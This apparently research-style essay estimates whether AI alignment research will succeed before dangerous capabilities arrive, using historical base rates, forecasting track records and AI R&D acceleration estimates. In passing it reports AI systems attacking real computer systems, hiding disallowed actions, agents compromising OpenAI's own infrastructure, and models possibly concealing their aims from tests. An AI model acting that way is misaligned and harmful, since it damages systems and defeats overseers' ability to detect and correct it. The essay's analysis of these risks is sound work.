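The roadmap contains one clear forecast of timing. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The company expected to achieve most of its goals by then, including consistent alignment audits, and to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule". Early 2027 is only weeks away, and the alignment goal is no longer on its list of goals.

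Missing a goal in the roadmap has no automatic consequence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no commitments. That probably makes the goals better forecasts, because a company punished for missing goals has a reason to choose easy ones, but it also makes them less useful to anyone who needs the work done.

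### Are the technical problems solved?

Anthropic's first annual *Public Benefit Report*, published in 2026, assesses the company against five "pillars" that define what success would look like. The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Anthropic explains this as a world in which companies can develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms".

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved." He thinks that if the problems are difficult but within reach of Anthropic's current methods, the company is in a good position and mainly needs to care about safety and do the work well. If the problems go far beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. Meeting the roadmap's goals wouldn't show which is true, because a company could meet all of them in either case.

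Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a narrower claim, about the company's current models. It argues that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But if models could hide their aims well enough, the test results and the experience with earlier models would both be misleading.

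Outsiders have checked this argument only lightly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Their verdict covers existing models, while a plan that depends on alignment research also needs the methods to work on much more capable ones.

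### Older programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit cofounded by Yudkowsky, has worked on alignment longer than almost anyone. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which planned to build a superhuman AI. Around 2001, its best guess was that its system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built the system, and Yudkowsky meanwhile concluded that making such a system safe was the more urgent problem. The institute turned to the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should behave.

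In 2017 MIRI began a new set of research projects, most of which it kept private. Three years later its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In 2024 the institute said it would put most of its effort into policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had set no deadline for the 2017 work, so it didn't miss one, but the report of failure is still useful evidence because it came from the people with most reason to hide it.

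MIRI's change of strategy is based on another forecast, that the rest of the field will fail too. A group whose own approach failed may know better than others how hard the problem is, or it may underestimate approaches it never tried.

Redwood Research, a small laboratory in Berkeley, set itself a much narrower goal in 2021. It wanted a language model that would continue a story without ever describing someone getting hurt, as practice for preventing rarer and more serious failures. Its researchers repeatedly searched for examples that fooled the model's filter and retrained the filter on them. This doubled the time people needed to find a new failure using the laboratory's tools, from 13 minutes to 26. But the goal was to have no failures at all, and in 2022 the team reported that it had fallen well short, since failures still turned up in random samples. The team also admitted that its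 first account of the results had been too positive.

The British government's research agency ARIA took a more mathematical approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program launched in 2024. The program's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted an AI system to supply proofs that its proposed actions would stay within agreed safety limits. To judge such proofs, people need a precise statement of what counts as safe and an accurate mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will affect, such as a power grid, because even a valid proof is of little use if the model is wrong.

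In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organization to develop the program's machine learning, and it put more emphasis on the program's mathematical tools. General-purpose AI models had been improving at mathematics so quickly that the program had less need to train its own. So far, the program has changed its plan because one part of the problem was easier than expected. The hardest part may be describing the world and the safety limits accurately, which faster theorem proving doesn't solve.

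### Has alignment gone better than expected?

Some researchers think alignment looks more manageable than it once did. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, argued in January 2026 that it increasingly looked solvable, though it was not solved. He pointed out that newer models misbehaved less often in automated tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, his colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that he would probably choose the considered values of one older Claude model over those of a typical person.

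Hubinger is still very worried about future models. People can check most of what today's models do, so they can find bad behavior and train it away. He expects the difficult part to begin when models do work that people can't evaluate, or learn to pursue their own goals over long tasks. On this view, good results so far are encouraging but don't show that alignment will succeed with those later models.

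Events since then have partly supported both views. Lindsey lists cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they knew were not allowed. He also writes that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behavior only in narrow situations. More capable models get more chances to do damage, so incidents can become more serious even as the rate of misbehavior in tests falls.

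People's earlier expectations are also hard to establish. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had predicted it would be very hard to make an AI understand what people value, and that GPT-4 already understood this quite well. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them. Both sides could find support in older writings, because nobody had written down a prediction with a date and a test. Similarly, most researchers who say they are pleasantly surprised never recorded how badly they expected things to be going by now.

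### How much can so few cases show?

Three of the ambitious goals have a known outcome: the Singularity Institute's AI, MIRI's projects from 2017 and Redwood's filter. All three failed. If goals like these succeeded 63 percent of the time, three in a row would fail with a probability of 0.37³, or about 5 percent, so the record is only just compatible with a success rate that high. It is strong evidence against a rate of 90 percent, which would produce three failures in a row once in a thousand times. But three outcomes are too few to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 40 percent with any confidence.

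Even that calculation assumes the three cases are typical and independent, but two come from the same institute, and all three were tiny compared with the teams now at AI companies. Other groups may have given up on equally ambitious goals without saying so. Adding Anthropic's completed goals would make the record look much better, but it would count preliminary work together with solving the problem.

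As in other fields, alignment programs have so far mostly finished the tasks they already knew how to do and struggled with those nobody knew how to do. Four more of Anthropic's goals are due by January 15, 2027, OpenAI's four-year deadline is in July 2027, and Amodei's target for interpretability is due by the end of that year.

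## How have forecasts of AI capabilities turned out?

A plan that requires alignment research to finish before dangerous capabilities arrive is less risky if those capabilities also tend to arrive later than forecast. In 2000 it would have been reasonable to expect this, because the abilities that the Dartmouth workshop and Japan's Fifth Generation project had aimed for were decades behind schedule. Since then, forecasters outside the AI companies have mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while the companies have usually expected to reach their own goals somewhat sooner than they did.

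### Outside forecasters

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top player on equal terms. He added that he didn't like making predictions. Less than two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley offered prizes for forecasting how AI systems would do on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). One of them, MATH, consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9 percent on MATH, and the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022. It reached 50.3 percent, far outside the range they had thought likely.

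Google published that result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the forecast would have looked much more accurate, so the forecast for June 2025 is a fairer test. The forecasters expected a score of 52 percent, which the head of the research group found startlingly high. AI almost reached that score three years early. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a forecasting question, records a best score of 94.8 percent by the start of 2025.

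Progress also beat the forecasts on general knowledge exams and video recognition. It was slower than forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers still work on pictures altered to fool them.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts. Some were specialists in AI and other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

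| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. But the four results are not independent, because they all required language models to get much better at reasoning. Anyone who failed to foresee that would have been wrong about all four.

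The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore can't explain their record on AI.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. In a survey that Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyze, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Forecasts for 2026 have again been too low in some areas. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of several groups. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end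 of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI had solved 94 percent by September 2026.

Todd says AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so he underestimated progress. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

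### Surveys of AI researchers

Several surveys have asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In both 2016 and 2022, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by about 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047.

Nobody can check those dates yet, but a revision that large suggests that they never had a firm basis. They also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2023 survey asked researchers nearly the same question, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, their answer was 2116.

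In a later survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, which was about 29 years away, but it happened in less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Claude had helped to find the proof, and a computer checked every step.

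### What companies forecast about themselves

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might "totally fail", but he also called both dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The dates were mainly targets and only weak forecasts.

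OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal by September 6, 2026. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

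Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded itself. Altman's original post had not explained what would count as an intern, so outsiders can't tell whether the company adjusted the definition to suit the result. The definition is still reasonable, since human interns also need direction. By that definition, OpenAI met its target on time. The harder goal, a system that does the research itself, isn't due until 2028.

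Amodei made a bolder forecast in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. A photo caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, changed "may" to "will", much as the 1968 headline about fusion had done with Rose's forecast.

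About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. Amodei had recently said his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams, not all. By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding product, put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic passed 90 percent at about that time, the forecast had a delay factor between 1.7 and 3.3.

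For programmers in general, the forecast took longer to come true, if it has. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved it to laugh at a year later, but when the year was up, *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new lines of code. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast false, partly because the number of lines is a poor measure of the work. Redwood Research similarly guessed that even a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

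Anthropic also expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In November 2026, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. Such systems will probably arrive later than Anthropic expected, though the forecast date hasn't passed yet.

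Todd concludes that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, one should expect it to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

### Self-driving cars

Companies have sometimes been much further off. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for taxi services by 2021, but the startup it was relying on closed in 2022. Elon Musk forecast in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its first robotaxi service in June 2025 with a few cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat.

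Self-driving cars drove well in ordinary conditions years before they could do without a driver. In 2016 Google's test cars in California covered about 5,000 miles for each time the human driver had to take over. An American typically drives about 13,000 miles a year, so the owner of such a car would have had to take over two or three times a year, probably while not paying attention. To remove the driver, engineers had to eliminate almost all of the remaining failures, many of which involved situations that rarely arise.

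In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals are still training them, partly because reading scans is only part of the job. Skeptics are sometimes right. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, correctly forecast that no single system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks, such as understanding a new film well, by the end of 2025. But he had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics.

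Outsiders sometimes expect developments too soon, particularly when they forecast specific events. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018, and a third did not come true.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of AI progress become less reliable if AI starts to speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this speedup. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress in one year that would otherwise have taken two, and automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.

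In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this claim on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It has not published enough about those expectations for outsiders to judge them.

METR had spent eleven weeks at the company studying the same question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI. On those figures, AI alone raised the pace of progress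 to about 1.7 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

That number is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.24. Anthropic also prevented METR from publishing most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic may have been slow to notice its own acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against this. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought the company had crossed it by November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterward.

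### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed public forecast of such a speedup. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors were independent, though one had worked at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but put the chance of a later year above 50%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about a year and a half. The best score on a coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, while they had predicted 85, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent of the scenario's.

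*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters' expectations hardly changed in August. After METR then published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

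The first grade covered many measures, while the second rests on one uncertain estimate of how much AI is contributing, so the two grades don't establish that the scenario has gone from late to early. The authors also graded themselves, although they published their predictions and results for others to check. Still, people who follow the subject full time, and whom many readers had thought alarmist, were surprised by how fast AI progressed.

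### Why the two groups err differently

| Forecast | Made by | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats a top Go player (2014) | Outsider | About 10 years | Under 2 years | 0.2 |
| About half of MATH solved (2021) | Outsiders | 3.8 years | 0.8 years | 0.2 |
| Major open mathematics problem solved (2024) | Surveyed researchers | About 29 years | Under 2 years | Under 0.1 |
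| A year of progress in *AI 2027* (2025) | Independent authors | 1 year | 1.3–1.5 years | 1.3–1.5 |
| Self-driving cars for the public (2012) | Google | 5 years | 8 years, in one area | 1.6 |
| AI writes 90% of code (2025) | Anthropic | 3–6 months | About 10 months, at Anthropic | 1.7–3.3 |
| AI research intern (2025) | OpenAI | 11 months | About 10 months, by its own definition | 0.9 |

Company leaders have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they can assign people and computing power to whatever they have promised. They also benefit from sounding optimistic, because they need investors and staff. Outsiders have less information and less to gain from optimism, and many remember how often earlier AI programs disappointed.

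The comparison is somewhat unfair because the outsiders were mostly forecasting test scores years ahead, while the recent company forecasts were about products and were made less than a year ahead. Still, the difference fits the earlier finding that programs meet their dates when they already know how to reach their goals. For most of the past decade, AI companies could improve language models with more computing power and data, whereas carmakers had no equally dependable way to eliminate rare failures.

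A given delay factor also adds less time to a short forecast. If a company expects a capability in six months, alignment researchers expect to need four years, and both take twice as long as expected, the researchers gain six months from the company's delay and lose four years to their own.

### Do measurable tasks overstate the danger?

Forecasters like benchmarks because the answers are easy to score, but developers can also train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Benchmarks may therefore show AI where it is improving fastest. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the story's opening did not mention that METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. The estimate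 also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

The Remote Labor Index is a partial check because it uses real freelance projects. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. AI is still much worse at these projects than at FrontierMath, but it has improved very quickly at both.

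Some dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are also easy to measure, because an attempt to break into a network either succeeds or fails. Hacking was the skill that forecasters most clearly underestimated in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and moved work on the model into more secure systems.

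An AI agent can be useful to an attacker at a success rate that would make a self-driving car useless. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of breaking into any one network and tries 50 of them independently, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

A plan that needs alignment research to come first requires that research to be done before the earliest dangerous capability arrives, and that capability may well be one that AI can practice and a computer can score. Benchmarks probably overstate how close AI is to other dangerous abilities, such as pursuing a hidden aim for months without anyone noticing. That would take sustained judgment and very few mistakes, and researchers have no good test for it.

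## What base rate follows, and does it apply to alignment research?

The record supports only rough ranges for how likely a research program is to reach its goal at all, how likely it is to do so on time, and how late it will be if it succeeds. The ranges below are for programs whose leaders did not know how to reach the goal when they started, because anyone planning to align AI systems much more capable than people is in that position.

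| Question | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will it ever succeed? | 20–60% | 43% of clinical trials had a positive result; people eventually reached 5 of the 14 dated breakthrough goals; 60% of Fox's curriculum teams finished |
| Will it succeed on time? | 5–20% | 5% of nuclear reactors, 13% of trials and 30% of thesis students met their dates |
| If it succeeds, what is the delay factor? | 1.5–4 | 1.4–2 for large engineering projects; 1.5–4 for the breakthrough goals that people reached |

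The range for eventual success is the least certain. Its upper end comes from teams writing textbooks, who at least knew what a finished textbook looked like, and its lower end is a guess. Five of the 14 goals (36 percent) were met, but those programs are all famous, and obscure ones that failed may have left no record. Some of the other nine goals, such as fusion power, may still be met.

The range for success on time assumes that a new kind of goal is unlikely to be much easier to schedule than a reactor. Its upper end allows for programs like the atomic bomb project, which finished about when its more careful forecasters expected. The ranges are roughly consistent with one another. If 40 percent of programs eventually succeed and 30 percent of those are on time, 12 percent of all programs succeed on time.

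### Correcting a stated probability

When a program's leaders give a probability of success, such as 80 percent, the survey of clinical trial investigators suggests one way to correct it. The calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80 percent is odds of 4.

On average, the investigators gave their trials a 59.6 percent chance of a positive result (odds of 1.48), and 43.3 percent had one (odds of 0.76). Their odds were therefore 1.93 times too high. A forecast of 80 percent has odds of 4, and dividing those odds by 1.93 gives 2.07, or a probability of about 67 percent. The investigators also gave their trials an average 72.2 percent chance of finishing on time, and 13.4 percent did, so those odds were 16.8 times too high. Dividing the odds by 16.8 turns a forecast of 80 percent into about 19 percent.

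Statisticians usually do this by subtracting the logarithms of the odds (log-odds), which gives the same answer. Subtracting percentage points wouldn't work, because the gap for timing was 58.8 points, which would turn a 50 percent chance of finishing on time into a negative probability.

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that everyone exaggerates by the same factor, and the trial investigators didn't. Those who were nearly sure of finishing on time did hardly better than those who had doubts, so when an investigator says 80 percent, the best estimate is probably closer to the overall rate of 13 percent than to 19 percent. The correction would also turn a stated 10 percent into less than 1 percent, although the few pessimists in the survey were fairly accurate. Nobody has shown that the leaders of alignment programs exaggerate as much as doctors do. It seems safer to borrow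 only the general pattern that confidence about dates should be discounted much more than confidence about results.

### Two base rates for hard problems

A clinical trial is a small undertaking compared with aligning superintelligent AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson looked for a base rate among much more ambitious goals. He wanted to estimate when AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. He considered how long researchers had been trying, how much effort they had put in, and how long similar efforts had taken, and he deliberately ignored all evidence about how close they were.

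He considered the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples that had succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. A list of successes makes science look more reliable than it is, so he made one estimate that tried to correct for this and another that was more optimistic.

His model treats each year of effort as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/*X*, then after *m* years of failure the chance in the next year falls to 1/(*X* + *m*), because each failure suggests that the problem is harder. The chance of success within the next *n* years is

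*n* / (*X* + *m* + *n* − 1).

Davidson's conservative estimate of *X* for this class is 300, which gives a field a 25 percent chance of succeeding within its first century. His optimistic estimate is 50, which gives about a 50 percent chance within 50 years.

One can apply the same formula to alignment. If serious work began around 2001, the field has gone 25 years without solving the problem. Its chance of doing so in the next four years is then 4/328, or about 1 percent, on the conservative estimate, and 4/78, or about 5 percent, on the optimistic one. A field starting today would have chances of 1.3 and 7.5 percent, so people who cite alignment's long history as proof that it is hopeless are overstating the effect of those 25 years.

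These figures are lower than the 5 to 20 percent range for success on time because they apply to any four-year period in a field's history. Leaders who announce a four-year target have usually seen something that makes it look possible.

Davidson calls the arguments behind his estimates fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from them by a factor of three or more. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial". Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty, and that other methods would give similar results from the same inputs.

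A bigger problem is that Davidson's method leaves out evidence about current systems. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of such an AI by 2036. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who use that evidence, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Neither date has arrived, and the two milestones aren't identical, but the contrast shows how far evidence about a particular case can move an estimate like Davidson's.

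The other attempt comes from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The number still open fell by half about every 117 years. A given conjecture therefore had about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved in any one year and about a 2.3 percent chance over four years, which is within the range from Davidson's formula.

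People are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the half-life look too short, but they are also more likely to remember very hard conjectures, which makes it look too long. Bergal suggests that the data may be informative about AI to the extent that AI's open theoretical problems resemble mathematical ones.

Progress in mathematics has since become much faster. With a half-life of 117 years, a conjecture that was open in 2020 had about a 3.5 percent chance of being resolved by 2026. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The old half-life describes how fast people solved problems without AI, so it is no longer a sensible forecast for problems that AI can attack in the same way. The most important question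 about alignment's base rate is whether alignment is one of those problems.

### Is any of this a fair comparison?

One objection is that famous programs are a biased sample. Suppose 40 of 100 programs succeed, and historians remember half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. They will know of 20 successes and 6 failures, and conclude that 77 percent of programs succeed. If they instead remember a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, they will conclude that 12 percent do.

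The remedy is to use lists compiled before the results were known, such as trial registries. These lists mostly cover smaller, more routine work, so the programs most like alignment research are badly sampled.

It is also unclear which reference class alignment belongs to. It is an unsolved scientific problem, but it is also safety engineering, and much of it is software development inside a company. Any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, which is known as the reference class problem. Davidson handles this by estimating a rate from each plausible class and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. That still leaves plenty of room for judgment, and a forecaster who already expects a certain answer can choose weights that produce it.

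The choice of reference class matters much less for predicting whether a program will be late than for predicting whether it will succeed. Theses, weapons, reactors, telescopes and fusion machines have little in common technically, yet most of them were late. Their success rates differ far more. It is therefore fairly likely that alignment research will take longer than its leaders forecast, but very uncertain whether it will succeed.

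Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained more generally that people used "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides counting similar cases. His examples included extending a trend, deferring to experts, doubling an estimate because things usually take longer than people expect, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He thought these methods benefited from the good reputation of reference class forecasting without having earned it. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class at all.

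Kokotajlo also quoted someone who claimed that, because nobody had ever seen AI improve explosively, people had to rely on the outside view to predict it. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases. He recommended dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method being used. He thought a reference class needs a decent number of cases that closely resemble the new one, and that anything looser is an analogy.

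One reader disagreed, replying that people misuse plenty of valuable words and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved his own predictions. Another thought the term still marked a real difference between looking for patterns and working out mechanisms.

By Kokotajlo's standard, the trial survey provides a reference class for clinical trials but only an analogy for alignment. That seems right, and is a good reason to use wide ranges and adjust them using direct evidence about alignment. The weakness of the analogy doesn't justify relying on the leaders' own forecasts, which have no track record.

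### From steam engines to P versus NP

Alignment researchers make similar comparisons. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the famous computer science question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.

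Hubinger uses the scale to explain why he still worries. If developers only need to train away bad behavior they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he doesn't think anyone has ruled out that it is as hard as the Apollo program. He is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

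The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* tries to put numbers on the scale, using AI models' estimates of how many years of full-time work each effort took.

| Effort | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to and including Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

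The essay compares how far each field had got after a similar amount of work. After about 10,000 person-years, steam safety was nearly finished, whereas rocket engineers were still test-firing captured German missiles. The essay tentatively places alignment between the two, at perhaps 10 to 20 percent done. That would imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam safety needed but far less than Apollo.

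The weak point is the estimate that 10 to 20 percent of alignment is done, because no one could measure that share without already knowing how hard alignment is. The estimates of past effort also differ by a factor of more than seven. The table is still useful for showing that P versus NP has taken less work than steam safety. P versus NP is hard because few people know how to make progress on it, and hiring more people might not help. If alignment is like Apollo, a government could speed it up with money, but if it is like P versus NP, money would do little until someone had the right idea.

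*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easier end of the scale, arguing that people would probably still fail unless governments and AI developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. Steam engineers had many decades to learn from exploding boilers, whereas alignment could be solvable but take longer than the time available.

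### Reasons to expect worse

Most programs that met their dates had a clear test of success, but alignment has no agreed test. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* proposes a definition that includes being able to get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligent AI. Anthropic's definition depends on whether companies can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe and irreversible harm. A company that kept its AI safe by barely letting it do anything might meet Anthropic's definition but not the first one.

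Whatever the definition, nobody can measure the result directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that developers can't safely put a very capable AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system.

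Because of this, an alignment program can fail without anyone noticing, unlike a fusion program, which clearly fails if it produces no electricity. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about a program whose researchers convince themselves and everyone else that a dangerous system is safe. Such a program would count as a success when it announced its result. The 20 to 60 percent range for eventual success is therefore too high if "success" means that the system really is safe, unless the evidence for its safety is very good.

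Alignment researchers also face a problem that changes as models become more capable, whereas the smallpox virus was the same in 1977 as in 1967. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that newer models are better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. If each new generation had a 97 percent chance of being safely aligned, independently of the others, the chance of ten in a row being safe would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent.

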